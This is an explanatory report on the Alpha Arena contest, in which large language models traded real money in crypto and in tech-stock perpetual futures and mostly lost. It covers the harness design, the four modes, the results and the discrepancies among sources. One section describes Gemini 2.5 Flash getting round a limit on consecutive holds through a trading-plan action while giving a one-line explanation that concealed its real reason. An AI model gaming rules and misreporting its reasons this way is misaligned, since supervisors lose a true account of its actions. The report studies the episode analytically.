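# The Alpha Arena Stock-Trading Contest and Why Its AI Models Lost Money

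## What the contest was and what was reported

Alpha Arena is a public trading contest for large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The startup Nof1 runs it. Each model gets an account with real money and trades it with no human approving or correcting its decisions. In the first round, Season 1, six models traded cryptocurrency in October and November 2025. Nof1 then moved to US technology stocks for the second round, Season 1.5.

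In Season 1.5, eight models traded in four parallel competitions. Each model had a separate $10,000 account for each competition, for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000. After two weeks, the accounts had together lost about a third of the money, more than $100,000, and only 6 of the 32 were profitable. Lee (2026) reported the result for Bloomberg News in *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing*, and Business Standard was among the outlets that reprinted the story in full.

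Each competition had its own set of instructions, called a mode. One was a general-purpose baseline, one stressed defence, one showed each model how its rivals were doing, and one required high leverage, which multiplies both gains and losses. A run is one model trading one account under one mode, and the figure of 6 in 32 refers to runs. Some other reports appear to disagree because they count differently. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*, wrote that Grok 4.20 was the only model to end in profit. That is about each model's total across its four accounts, and a model can have a winning account and still be down overall. A press release from SUI Group, an investor in Nof1, spreads the 32 results over both seasons, but eight models in four modes already make 32, so all of them belong to Season 1.5.

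### Dates and line-up

Season 1.5 of the contest officially ran from November 20 to December 3, 2025, according to Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a science-fair paper that draws on Nof1's own pages and gives the fullest calendar. Lu also lists a test phase from November 12 and further trading until December 12. Dudov agrees that the contest closed on December 3. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announced that the season was live with $320,000 deployed on November 19, a day before Lu's official start, and ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) quoted his post the next day. People often date the contest to May 2026, which is when Bloomberg wrote about it. ThinkAdvisor carried the story on May 6, five months after the round had closed.

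Trading before and after the official season can mislead anyone comparing figures. The accounts stayed active, so a balance copied from Nof1's site a week late differs from the balance at the season's end. Lu's records show one DeepSeek account at $7,890 on December 3 and $5,880 on December 10.

In Lu's table, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose about 3 percent between the mornings of November 19 and December 3. Someone who held an index fund over that period would have made a little money, so a general fall in share prices does not explain the losses either.

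Seven companies' models took part:

- Grok 4.20 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI
- GPT-5.1, from OpenAI
- Gemini 3 Pro, from Google
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic
- DeepSeek V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek
- Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, also Chinese
- Qwen3-Max, from Alibaba

Grok 4.20 entered the contest anonymously. At the launch, ForkLog could describe it only as a secret model from a leading laboratory, and xAI had not yet released it to the public. By December 8 its identity was known, and Çelebi (2025), in *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*, reported that it had gained about 12 percent while the OpenAI and Google models lost money. Çelebi wrongly called the contest a simulation; the money and the trades were real. The winner's result was therefore public in December, and Bloomberg's story in May brought the worse overall result for the whole field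 to a wide readership.

Newer models have since superseded all eight. Grok 4.5, for example, has superseded both Groks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July 2026 that it was the smartest model yet from Musk's company, by then named SpaceXAI. The losses are evidence about the models of late 2025, and the 32 results don't show whether a current model would do better under the same conditions.

### Why Nof1 uses markets, and what it sells

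Nof1 presents itself as a research laboratory for AI in finance. Its case for trading contests starts with a criticism of fixed exams, the usual way of testing models. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the company's technical account of Season 1, argues that exam questions soon end up in the text used to train new models, so a high score may reflect memory. It adds that even a fresh exam does not measure how a model manages a long series of decisions in which earlier choices constrain later ones and mistakes have consequences. Azhang wrote in his launch post, "Most AI benchmarks test knowledge, our goal is to test judgement."

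A live market avoids the first objection because no model can have memorised next week's price of Nvidia. Replaying old markets would be cheaper, but a model trained on accounts of the March 2020 crash can use the outcome to choose its trades. This error is called look-ahead bias. Nof1 also preferred real money to paper trading, in which a program only records imaginary trades. Paper trades do not show what happens when a real order meets a buyer or seller who may know more.

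According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Nof1 takes its approach from DeepMind, the Google laboratory that developed AI systems by having them play games. A further argument for testing AI in markets is that a game has fixed rules, whereas a market changes as its participants change, so a stronger trader meets harder opposition and the test cannot become obsolete.

The case is weaker on the second objection. The contest avoids the problem of memorisation, but its scores are much noisier than those of an exam, where each answer is right or wrong. Trading profit depends on luck, fees and price movements during that fortnight as well as judgement, so a bad decision can make money. Nof1 acknowledged such limits in Season 1. It listed biased prompts, small samples and a short trading period among the flaws, wrote that it did not expect any model to do well, and warned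 that early successes might be luck.

Nof1 is also a business, and Bloomberg's story (reprinted in Business Standard) describes its main product as a system that lets retail traders (individuals who trade for themselves) build AI agents to carry out their own strategies. SUI Group, which invested $3 million in the company in 2026, says a consumer platform is due to follow the next season of the contest.

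Nof1 sells AI trading, but heavy losses by unaided models fit its sales argument. Azhang told Bloomberg that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves", and that they need a very sophisticated harness and data platform even to have a chance. A harness, which is what Nof1 builds, is the software around a model that feeds it data, prompts it for a decision and carries the decision out. SUI Group presents the losses as having validated Nof1's core thesis.

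There is little reason to doubt the losses, because the trades went through a public blockchain, a shared ledger that outsiders can inspect. Nof1 gave that openness as one of its reasons for choosing the venue. The cause of the losses is less certain. All eight models traded through a harness that Nof1 had designed, so the fault could lie with the models, the harness, or the combination. Azhang mostly blames the models. He told Bloomberg that they are good at research and at finding the right tool for a task, but bad at weighing the many things that move a stock, such as analysts' ratings or share purchases by a company's own executives. He said they also mistime trades, choose the wrong size for them and trade too often. These faults have different remedies, and the total loss does not show how much each one contributed.

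### Long, short, leverage and liquidation

A long position gains when the price rises. A trader who goes long at $100 and closes at $105 makes $5. A short position gains when the price falls. A trader who goes short at $100 makes $5 by closing at $95 and loses $5 by closing at $105.

Futures are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. An ordinary future has an end date, and its price converges with that of the underlying asset as the date approaches. A perpetual future has no end date. A trader who buys a perpetual on Tesla at $400 and closes it at $410 makes $10 without owning a Tesla share. Because there is no end date to bring the two prices together, exchanges keep them close with regular funding payments between traders. When the contract trades above the asset's price, holders of long positions pay holders of short ones, which makes long positions less attractive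 and pushes the contract's price back down. When it trades below, holders of short positions pay holders of long ones.

Leverage is the size of the positions held divided by the money in the account. With $10,000 in the account and $50,000 in positions, leverage is 5, and a 2 percent price move adds or removes $1,000, a tenth of the account. Exchanges also use the word for the size of a single position divided by its margin, the part of the account that the trader sets aside to back it. MetaMask, a maker of crypto wallets, gives new traders the rule that order size equals margin times leverage. The two measures of leverage differ whenever some of the account isn't set aside as margin.

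Liquidation is the forced closing of a position when losses have nearly used up the margin, the money backing it. At a leverage setting of 10, a 10 percent move in the wrong direction would use up the whole margin. The exchange closes the position somewhat before that point, so the trader cannot wait for the price to recover.

Nof1 published the details of one trade from Season 1. On October 19, 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 in its account and went long 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000, with the leverage setting at 20. The exchange would have liquidated the position at $103,972, less than 4 percent below the purchase price, but Claude had set a stop-loss to sell earlier, at $106,361. By the early hours of October 20, the account also held two other long positions. The three positions totaled about $91,000 against $12,296 in the account, so the account's overall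 leverage was 7.4. Bitcoin then reached Claude's target of $111,000, and the position closed automatically. The price had risen less than 3 percent, but the gain before fees was about $1,840, or 18 percent of the account's value at the start of the trade. A fall to the liquidation price would have cost about $2,500.

### Contracts in place of shares

The models traded perpetual futures that follow the prices of US tech stocks. Bloomberg's story describes them as trading the stocks, but they bought no shares, and a holder of the Microsoft contract, for example, has no vote at Microsoft and no claim on the company. The contracts came from trade.xyz, a platform that runs on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. The trade records that Lu reproduces carry the platform's prefix, as in "xyz:MSFT" for Microsoft. Sina lists the other contracts as Tesla, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, the software company Palantir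 and an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Traders post margin and collect profits in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.

Nof1 had practical reasons to stay with Hyperliquid after Season 1. The exchange never closes, its records are public, and software can connect to it easily. Nof1 also wanted leverage, reasoning that it brings results sooner and stress-tests how a model handles risk. But the choice of venue matters in three ways for anyone who reads the outcome as a verdict on AI and the stock market.

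The first concerns trading hours. trade[XYZ]'s *Overview* explains that the contracts trade around the clock, while the underlying shares trade only in market hours. Between November 20 and December 3, the US stock market was open for regular trading for about 55 of 336 hours, because the period included two weekends and Thanksgiving. On weekday nights, other markets, such as those for index futures, still supply a price. At weekends they do not, so the platform has to produce its own. Blockworks Research's *Weekends are for trading* described the method for the index contract a month before the round. The reference price starts from Friday's last outside price and moves slowly in the direction that buyers and sellers on the platform push it. The price that decides liquidations has to stay within a band around Friday's close, which extends in each direction by one divided by the maximum leverage.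 With a maximum of 20, that is 5 percent either way, so an index that closed at $10,000 could move between $9,500 and $10,500. When outside markets reopen, the reference price jumps to the outside price within seconds. The price of a position held over the weekend could therefore adjust to two days of news all at once. trade[XYZ] has since changed some of these rules, and the band can now shift in stages. Phantom, another wallet maker, tells its users to expect the prices of such contracts to differ from Nasdaq prices, especially outside market hours.

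Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, was also much lower than in the real shares. Blockworks Research counted $5.16 million of trading in the index contract on Saturday, October 18, and $7.89 million on Sunday, October 19. Trading in Nvidia's shares totals tens of billions of dollars on a normal weekday. At a leverage of 20, a $10,000 account can hold a $200,000 position, which is about 4 percent of that Saturday's volume. Orders of that size in a thin market tend to get worse prices than the last one shown on the screen. The problem is worst on weekends, and it would have affected a model that traded only during New York hours much less.

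The contest differed most from ordinary investing in its use of borrowing. Under Federal Reserve rules, a customer of a US broker can generally borrow up to half the price of a stock, which limits leverage at purchase to 2. In the high-leverage mode of Season 1.5, according to Lu, every trade used a leverage of 20 on the Nasdaq index and 10 on anything else. Short selling was also easier, because a short seller of real shares must first borrow them, while on trade.xyz a short position is the other side of the same contract and a model could open one as easily as a long one. The leverage matters to the claim that opened Bloomberg's story, that AI is not ready to replace a fund manager. Few fund managers work with ten times their clients' money, and one who did would also be in serious trouble after a 10 percent fall in Tesla.

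## How a model made and carried out a trade

The best description of how Alpha Arena's models traded is the technical post that Nof1 published during Season 1, the cryptocurrency round. Nof1 revised the harness for the stock round but has not described the new version in similar detail, so most of what outsiders know about the mechanics comes from the earlier version.

### The decision loop

About every two to three minutes, the harness sent each model a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt gave fixed instructions on expected fees, position sizes and the format of the answer. The user prompt contained the latest market data and the state of the model's account. The harness then turned the model's structured answer into orders on Hyperliquid.

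In Season 1, a model could take four actions in each of six cryptocurrencies: open a long position, open a short position, hold, or close. It could not add to a position or partly close it, so after opening one, it could only hold the whole position or close it.

All six models received the same instructions and data. Nof1 gave them no extra training and left the settings that control randomness at their defaults. For every model except Qwen3-Max, it also set reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers, to the highest available level. Qwen3-Max, which Sina lists as the winner of Season 1, ran without that setting.

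Nof1 kept the loop simple because it worried that models would lose track of a prompt with too much in it. The models could not search the web or run code to check their arithmetic. A model saw its open positions and the exit plan for each, but not its earlier reasoning or decisions.

### What the model saw

Anyone could read the user prompts on Nof1's site. Nof1 withheld the system prompt and wrote that it might release it at some point.

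For each coin, the user prompt gave the current price, the last ten prices at three-minute intervals, and a set of technical indicators, which are calculations traders run on past prices to look for trends. The exponential moving average, for example, gives recent prices more weight. MACD is the gap between a short-term moving average and a longer-term one. The relative strength index (RSI) compares recent rises with recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100. By convention, traders call an asset overbought above 70 and oversold below 30. The prompt also included similar figures on a four-hour scale, the funding rate, and the number of contracts outstanding. Since the indicators all come from the same price history, a long list of them holds less information than it appears to.

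In Season 1, Nof1 gave the models no news and expected them to infer events from prices, as far as prices reflected them. The prompt introduced the data as "predictive signals so you can discover alpha". Alpha is the part of a return that does not come from the market or a common style of investing. The wording implies that the signals predict prices, and a model that accepts this has a reason to trade when it might do better to wait.

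### Claude's bitcoin trade from entry to exit

Nof1 published Claude's bitcoin trade of October 19, the source of the leverage example above, to show how the loop works. The trade began at 10:10 a.m. New York time, about 40 hours after Claude started trading. Claude had $8,309 of available cash and one open position, a long in the token XRP.

Claude first reviewed its XRP position, which it planned to close if bitcoin fell below $105,000. It checked the bitcoin price and kept the position. It then went through the other coins and chose bitcoin, judging that the price had strong momentum and was breaking out of a range.

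Nof1 let the models choose the size of their positions. Claude committed 40 percent of its available cash, or about $3,323, at 20x leverage. That made a position of about $66,500, or roughly 0.62 bitcoin at the prompt's price of $107,982.50. Its answer contained a short written justification and the following fields.

| Field | Claude's answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and signal | Bitcoin, buy to enter | Opens a long position |
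| Quantity | 0.62 | Sets the size |
| Leverage | 20 | Sets the margin behind the position |
| Profit target | $111,000 | Closes the position at a gain |
| Stop-loss | $106,361 | Closes the position at a loss |
| Invalidation condition | Four-hour RSI falls back below 40 | Names a sign that the reason for the trade no longer holds |
| Confidence | 0.72 | Rates the trade on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Amount at risk | $997 | Estimates the loss at the stop |

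Nof1 added the justification, confidence score and exit plan while developing the prompt. It wrote that these additions improved performance but gave no figures.

The trade made money, but Claude's case for it was selective. Bitcoin had been higher, at $108,108, twelve minutes earlier, so the prices of the last half hour do not show a breakout. Claude described the four-hour RSI as recovering from oversold, but the lowest reading in the prompt was 35.8. Claude also did not mention that, on the same four-hour scale, MACD was negative and the shorter moving average was well below the longer one. Chart traders usually read both as signs of a downward trend.

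The confidence score is also hard to interpret. A price with no tendency to rise or fall has about a 36 percent chance of reaching a target $2,974 above the purchase price before a stop $1,665 below it. Claude's score of 0.72, read as a probability, is twice that, but Nof1 does not explain whether the models were supposed to give a probability. Nof1 nevertheless tied position size to the score. It also found that the models' confidence appeared unrelated to how well they traded.

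The order for 0.62 bitcoin filled at $108,026, which was $43.50 above the price in the prompt, so Claude paid about $27 more in total. Either the market had moved while Claude was reasoning, or the order matched a higher offer.

Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, Claude re-evaluated the position 443 times, about once every 128 seconds, and held it each time. This takes a lot of consistency, because frequent calls can turn small inconsistencies into a lot of trading. If a model had a 1 percent chance on each call of closing a position for no good reason, the position would have only about a 1 percent chance of lasting through 443 calls.

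By the last call before the exit, bitcoin had reached $110,857.50. Claude noted that the target was only $142.50 away and chose to let the position close automatically. Its answer repeated the original stop, target and confidence of 0.72, and left the justification blank. The confidence score had not changed, even though the trade was now far more likely to reach its target than at the start. Claude may have copied the old score from the account data supplied by the harness instead of reassessing the trade. The prompt also gave the account's Sharpe ratio (its return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of its returns), which Nof1 had included to discourage risky behaviour. Claude did not mention the ratio in its reasoning at entry or exit.

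The position then closed at the target without further decision from Claude. Software can act on a stop or a target between calls because each is a price, but an invalidation condition is a sentence, which the model had to check in this loop. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied four agents at their own company, Hygentra, with a similar division of labour, in which a model sets the stop and the target and software carries out the exits. Across 2,627 closed positions, most of them simulated, 97.5 percent of the gross loss fell within the stops the agents had declared. The software contributed at least as much to that result as the models did.

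### What the stock round added

ForkLog reported that Season 1.5 also gave the models market news and data, memory, and what it called reflexive self-improvement, which presumably means that a model reviewed its own trades and adjusted its approach. Lu and Wang's *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* lists the new data as news, sentiment about the economy, company fundamentals (figures such as revenue and profit) and order books for indices (lists of outstanding offers to buy and sell).

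A model deciding whether to buy Nvidia could consider an earnings report as well as the price chart. It also had to decide how much the report mattered, and Azhang later told Bloomberg that the models were bad at this kind of judgement.

Nof1 has not explained how the harness chose the news, how often it called the models, what the memory contained or what the self-improvement changed. The choice of news alone could have had a large effect. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed agents run by their company, DX Research Group. The agents could trade about 100 contracts, but their prompt displayed a short list that included the three biggest gainers. The agents picked the third-biggest gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The models in Season 1.5 may similarly have overlooked a stock if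 the harness left out a headline about it.

Memory may not have helped either. One agent in the same study opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had already been deleted, and it was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more directly. It had five models trade with imaginary money for about 30 days and compared accounts with memory against matching accounts without it. Grok 4.20's return was 2.91 percentage points higher with memory, and Qwen3-Max's was 6.50 points lower. Both models had also traded in Season 1.5. Luck could account for much of the difference in returns over a single month, but the models clearly varied in how they used memory. GPT-5.4, for example, searched its memory 332 times but stored only one entry, a general rule that it kept reusing.

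Sina reports that Nof1 publicly archived the prompts, reasoning and orders of Season 1.5. Outsiders can read individual decisions in such an archive, but they cannot use it to isolate the effect of news or memory. To measure those effects, Nof1 would have to run the same models at the same time with and without each addition. Comparing the two seasons would not isolate them either, because the assets, the prompt and some of the models changed along with the data. According to Sina, Nof1 plans to compare models given different information in later experiments.

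The models still seem to have depended on what the harness sent them. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* lists web search, longer thinking and the ability to take several steps among the planned Season 2 additions, which suggests that Season 1.5 did not fully offer them.

One decision can produce many entries in the public trade records. Lu and Wang list nine purchases of the Nasdaq index contract by Grok 4.20 within about three seconds on December 11, all at $25,732. Grok much more likely placed one order, which the exchange filled in pieces from different sellers, than made a series of small trades to test the market, as Lu and Wang suggest. A reasoning model could hardly have made nine separate decisions in that time. Counting each entry as a decision would therefore overstate how often a model chose to trade.

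### Failures that Nof1 found during development

While building the Season 1 harness, Nof1 found that seemingly small changes to a prompt could change how a model traded. It described several failures, but these are a developer's observations rather than controlled measurements. Nof1 did not report how often each occurred, and some involved models that never took part in the contest.

Early prompts listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the figures in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained it, and so reversed the trend. For example, the ten bitcoin prices in Claude's prompt rose from $107,726.50 to $107,982.50, and a model reading them backwards would mistake the rise for a fall. Nof1 fixed the immediate error by listing the oldest data first. Since the instructions were explicit, the models are the more likely cause, and Nof1 suspects that they have a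 built-in expectation about the order of such data.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Before launching a market in which 3,505 agents would trade crypto tokens with their users' money, they tested a series of prompts. In one version, a sentence in the eighth paragraph gave the fee for every trade as 2.3 percent, and agents cited it in 3 percent of their reasoning traces. When the sentence was moved to the first paragraph, agents cited it in 74 percent, though the model, the wording and the market were unchanged. Fees also became the leading reason in 32.5 percent of decisions not to trade, until a further rewrite of the prompt brought the share below 10 percent.

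The agents in that study all ran on one Qwen model, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. The result still matters for Alpha Arena, where Nof1 rewrote the system prompt after trading costs dominated the results of early runs. The final prompt included instructions about fees, but Nof1 kept it private, so outsiders can't tell how much its wording encouraged or discouraged trading.

A second failure came from Nof1's vocabulary. Its prompts used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, and the models sometimes guessed the meaning correctly and sometimes could not decide what to do. Clear definitions solved the problem. Nof1 accepted that the terms were ambiguous but argued that a reliable model should make a sensible assumption and carry on. That is a fair standard, but the harness is the more likely cause of the failure. Misreading the figure could matter a lot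 to a model that used it to size positions. At 40 percent of cash and a leverage of 20, as in Claude's trade, a $500 misunderstanding changes the position by $4,000.

Precise wording can also lead agents to misread a prompt. In the tests by Barton and colleagues, users could set how actively their agent traded on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt translated the settings into percentages meant as rough guidance, but the agents treated them as firm rules. As a result, agents on the highest setting traded less than agents on the middle one. After the developers replaced the exact numbers with comparisons, trading activity increased with the setting, as intended.

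Models also had trouble with their own exit plans. GPT-5 wrote "EMA20 reclaim" in a plan, apparently meaning that the price would climb back above its 20-period moving average, and later could not work out how to apply the phrase. The harness was probably the main cause, because it passed the plan from call to call without the reasoning behind it.

In another case, a small Qwen model, not the Qwen3-Max that competed, made an arithmetic mistake. It bought at $4,463.70 and planned to take a 0.5 percent profit at $4,477.47, but the correct target was about $4,486. On a later call, the model detected the discrepancy and held the position instead of taking the profit. A harness that calculated the target from the percentage would have prevented the model's mistake.

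Nof1 thought that more context might fix some of these problems, but a record of past decisions creates new ones. In pre-launch tests by Barton and colleagues, agents cited rules they had made up, such as "Rule A", in 57 percent of sell decisions. The share fell to 3 percent after the developers removed wording that sounded like law, forbade invented rules, and told the agents to treat earlier decisions as context, not precedent.

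### Getting round a limit on holding

Nof1 used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test a trial version of the harness. In this version, Nof1 showed the model its previous actions, gave it an extra action for setting a trading plan, and asked for a one-line explanation with each answer. Nof1 also temporarily barred the model from choosing to hold more than three times in a row.

When Gemini reached the limit, its internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then set a trading plan, gave a neutral explanation that did not mention the real reason, and went back to holding. Setting the plan broke up the run of holds without changing any position, so Gemini followed the limit as written but not its purpose. Nof1 called this rule-gaming and treated it as a sign of possible deception.

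The harness largely explains the evasion. Its limit on holding pushes a model to act even when doing nothing is best, and the extra action offered an easy way around the limit. Under the same limit, Claude could not have held its bitcoin through 443 evaluations without doing something else at least 110 times. Nof1 does not report whether the instructions explained the limit's purpose or barred the model from using a plan to get around it. If they did neither, Gemini's choice was arguably a reasonable response to a bad rule.

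The harness is harder to blame for the misleading explanation. One line leaves little room for detail, but Gemini could have used it to say that the plan was a way to keep holding. A supervisor who read only the line Gemini wrote would have believed that it had a trading reason for its action.

A program that checked for broken rules would not have caught this either, because Gemini broke none. Zhao and colleagues used such a program in a version of their test with explicit trading rules, and GPT-5.4's pass rate on the mandatory ones was 68 percent. That rate measures plain violations, not evasion. To find out how common evasion is, a developer would have to repeat the situation many times and compare the model's stated reasons with its internal reasoning. Nof1 reported this comparison for one test model, which did not trade in either season.

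## Four sets of instructions and 32 results

In Season 1, small changes in prompt wording altered how models traded. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported in November 2025 that Nof1 planned to test several prompts in parallel in the next round. Season 1.5 did this with its four modes, which ran at the same time and so faced the same market.

### What each mode changed

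New Baseline was the reference point. It used the expanded harness, and according to Sina it put no further restrictions on the models.

Monk Mode told the models to protect their capital. Lu and Wang, who are high-school students, write that it added guardrails and risk thresholds and encouraged the models to trade less often. Sina reports that it required strict stop-losses. Neither account specifies whether software enforced these limits or the prompt only stated them. If software enforced them, any losses avoided were partly due to the harness.

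The Situational Awareness mode showed each model its rivals' results and its own rank. Lu and Wang say the aim in this mode was to finish first, not to grow the account over the long term. With that aim, a model in seventh place has little to lose from a large gamble, since eighth is hardly worse, and a model with a big lead can protect it by trading less.

Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade, as ForkLog reported at the launch. Sina describes the mode as lifting the limits on leverage, which is a weaker condition. The mode was less extreme relative to the others than its name suggests. It set leverage for single stocks at 10, while average leverage in seven of the New Baseline accounts was between 8.1 and 9.4, according to Lu and Wang's figures. For a model that traded only single stocks, leverage was nearly the same in the two modes.

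### Results by model and mode

Nobody has published all 32 results in one place. Smith, writing for the news site Aigazine, listed ten from Nof1's leaderboard, and Lu and Wang recorded the New Baseline and Monk Mode accounts of seven models. Seven results appear in both sets, and all seven match. Both sets come from the same accounts, so the match confirms that Lu and Wang copied those figures correctly. Figures marked † come from Lu and Wang alone.

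| Model | New Baseline, about Dec. 12 | Monk Mode, about Dec. 12 | Situational Awareness, about Dec. 12 | Max Leverage, about Dec. 12 | Average of all four, Dec. 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +0.5% | +3.7% | +34.6% | +1.9% | +11.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | −19.6%† | −12.5% | – | +8.9% | −10.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −57.7%† | −10.4% | – | – | −36.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | −41.4%† | −6.8% | – | – | −40.5% |
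| DeepSeek V3.1 | −50.5%† | +7.3% | – | – | −40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −64.9%† | −10.9% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −54.3%† | −19.2%† | – | – | – |
| Grok 4 | – | – | – | – | – |

The averages come from another article by Smith, which gives five models' balances eight days after the official close on December 3. The date of the other figures is inferred. Lu and Wang's weekly records show Grok 4.20's New Baseline account with $11,220 on December 3 and $10,314 on December 10, so its last balance, $10,048, probably dates from after December 10. Their trade records also show DeepSeek and Grok 4.20 closing large positions within 80 seconds of each other on the morning of December 12, probably because Nof1 was ending the trading. The leaderboard that Gairola described in January had Grok accounts in four of the top six places, as Smith's does.

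Six results in the table are positive, which matches Business Standard's count of 6 in 32. That count, and perhaps the loss of a third, may therefore describe the accounts in mid-December instead of at the official close. The difference could be large. DeepSeek's New Baseline account, the one that kept falling after the close, ended at $4,947, and more than half of its loss came after December 3.

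The missing results must be worse on average than the published ones. The 17 accounts with known results lost about $29,000 in total. If the whole field lost a third of its $320,000, the other 15 accounts lost about $77,500, or roughly half their starting money. DeepSeek's four accounts, for example, averaged $5,940 on December 11, or $23,760 in total. Its New Baseline and Monk Mode accounts held about $17,700 the day before, leaving only about $6,100 for the other two, which had started with $20,000 in total.

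Early leads also disappeared. On the first day, ForkLog reported Gemini's Max Leverage account at $11,743, a gain that high leverage can produce in hours. None of the six accounts that finished in profit was Gemini's.

### The best run

Grok 4.20 made the largest profit, in Situational Awareness. Its return is usually given as 34.59 percent, for a balance of $13,459, but at least three other balances have been reported for the same account. Dudov gives $14,673 for the official close, Voloskovets gives $16,171, and Aigazine published another leaderboard with $16,968. All four may have been correct when they were copied. The lowest is about a fifth below the highest, so how impressive the run looks depends considerably on the date.

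Reports of Grok's average over the four modes are similarly confused. Sina prints 12.11 percent next to the 34.59 percent for the single run, as if both covered the same period. Smith attributes the 12.11 percent to the two official weeks, whereas the four later figures average 10.2 percent.

Smith also writes that Grok stayed in profit under every mode, which may not have been true at the official close. An average gain of 12.11 percent means a total of about $44,800 across the four accounts. If Dudov's balance and Lu and Wang's figures for December 3 are right, three of the accounts held $14,673, $11,220 and $9,946, which leaves about $9,000 for Max Leverage. Two of the four accounts would then have ended the contest at a loss. The three sources may have recorded the balances at different hours, so this calculation casts doubt on Smith's claim but doesn't disprove it.

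On both dates, most of Grok's profit came from one account. In the later figures, $3,459 of the total gain of about $4,070 came from the Situational Awareness account, and the other three accounts gained 2 percent on average.

Business Standard reports that Grok made only 158 trades in that run, against 1,418 for Qwen3-Max under the same prompt. Over 14 days, that is about 11 trades a day for Grok and 101 for Qwen. Trading less may have helped Grok make a profit, since each trade costs money. But the models could see their rank in this mode, which could also have caused the difference in trading if models trade less when they are ahead. Sina similarly points out that the contest cannot show whether Grok traded little because it saw its rank or because of the market.

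Trade counts also depend on how split orders are recorded. Lu and Wang found about 1,005 entries in Grok's Monk Mode records for December 3 to 12 and about 200 in New Baseline, yet the Monk Mode account paid less than a third as much in fees over the season. An account that traded five times as much would be unlikely to pay so much less in fees, so split orders probably explain much of the difference in entries. They could also have inflated Qwen's count, but a ninefold gap is large enough that Qwen very likely did trade more.

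### What an index fund would have earned

A $320,000 investment in the S&P 500 would have earned about $10,000 during the contest, and nearly all of that gain remained on December 10. Lu and Wang's trade records include prices for the contract that tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index closer to what the models traded. The contract rose 4 percent, from $24,279 on the morning of November 21 to $25,263 on the morning of December 12. Those dates don't quite match the contest's, but the increase suggests that technology stocks rose along with the wider market.

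Four of the six profitable runs beat the S&P 500's 3 percent return. The other two, Grok's New Baseline and Max Leverage accounts, earned less than the index.

This count depends on when the accounts started. Lu and Wang's tables begin with $10,000 on November 12, in the test phase, and show balances that had already changed a week later. If Nof1 did not reset the accounts at the launch, the fair comparison starts on November 12. The S&P 500 was almost flat from then until December 3, and all six profitable runs beat it.

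A model that held cash and never traded would have finished with $10,000, beating 26 of the 32 runs.

### How the crypto round compared

Season 1 had one prompt and one account per model, so its results fit in a shorter table. Sina and the Protos article *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* report the same returns, but ForkLog printed different closing balances for the four losing models.

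| Model | Return at the close, November 3, 2025 | Return implied by ForkLog's balances | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% | +5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% | 38 |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% | 238 |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% | – |

The discrepancy changes the order of Grok 4 and Gemini but makes little difference to the six accounts' combined loss, which was 28 percent by one set of figures and 30 percent by the other. The stock round's loss of about a third was no improvement, even though the models now had news and memory and several were newer versions. The assets and the market had also changed, so these additions may still have helped. But the result makes it hard to argue that a lack of news was the main reason for the losses in Season 1.

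The closing date affected the results of this round too. Protos reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by October 27. A week later, Qwen had kept less than a quarter of that gain and DeepSeek almost none of it.

Trading less often did not reliably prevent losses. Qwen won with 43 trades and Gemini lost more than half its money with 238, but Claude made even fewer trades than Qwen and lost 31 percent. According to Protos, all six models made money on only 25 to 30 percent of their trades, so Qwen did not win by being right more often. A model that makes money on 30 percent of its trades breaks even only if its average winning trade is more than 2.3 times as large as its average losing one. Qwen's winning trades must have been at least that large relative to its losing ones, while Claude's were too small to make up for its losses.

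### Habits that lasted and habits that changed

Claude preferred long positions in both rounds. Nof1 found that it rarely went short in Season 1, and Azhang told Bloomberg that it again tended to go long in the stock round. The same version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, traded in both, so the preference persisted when the market, prompt and data changed. Gemini was willing to go short in both rounds, even though Google's Gemini 3 Pro had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro by the stock round.

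Claude's New Baseline account lost 54 percent in the stock round, even though Claude's preference should have helped in a rising market. A model can be right about the market's general direction and still lose heavily if it buys before short falls, sells before recoveries or pays too much in fees.

Qwen's appetite for risk also lasted. In Season 1 it took the largest positions, often several times the size of those of GPT-5 and Gemini, and in Season 1.5 Azhang described it as comfortable with high leverage. Nof1 found other differences in the first round and the trials before it:

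- Qwen reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest.
- Qwen set its stops and targets closest to the purchase price, and Grok 4 and DeepSeek usually set theirs farthest away.
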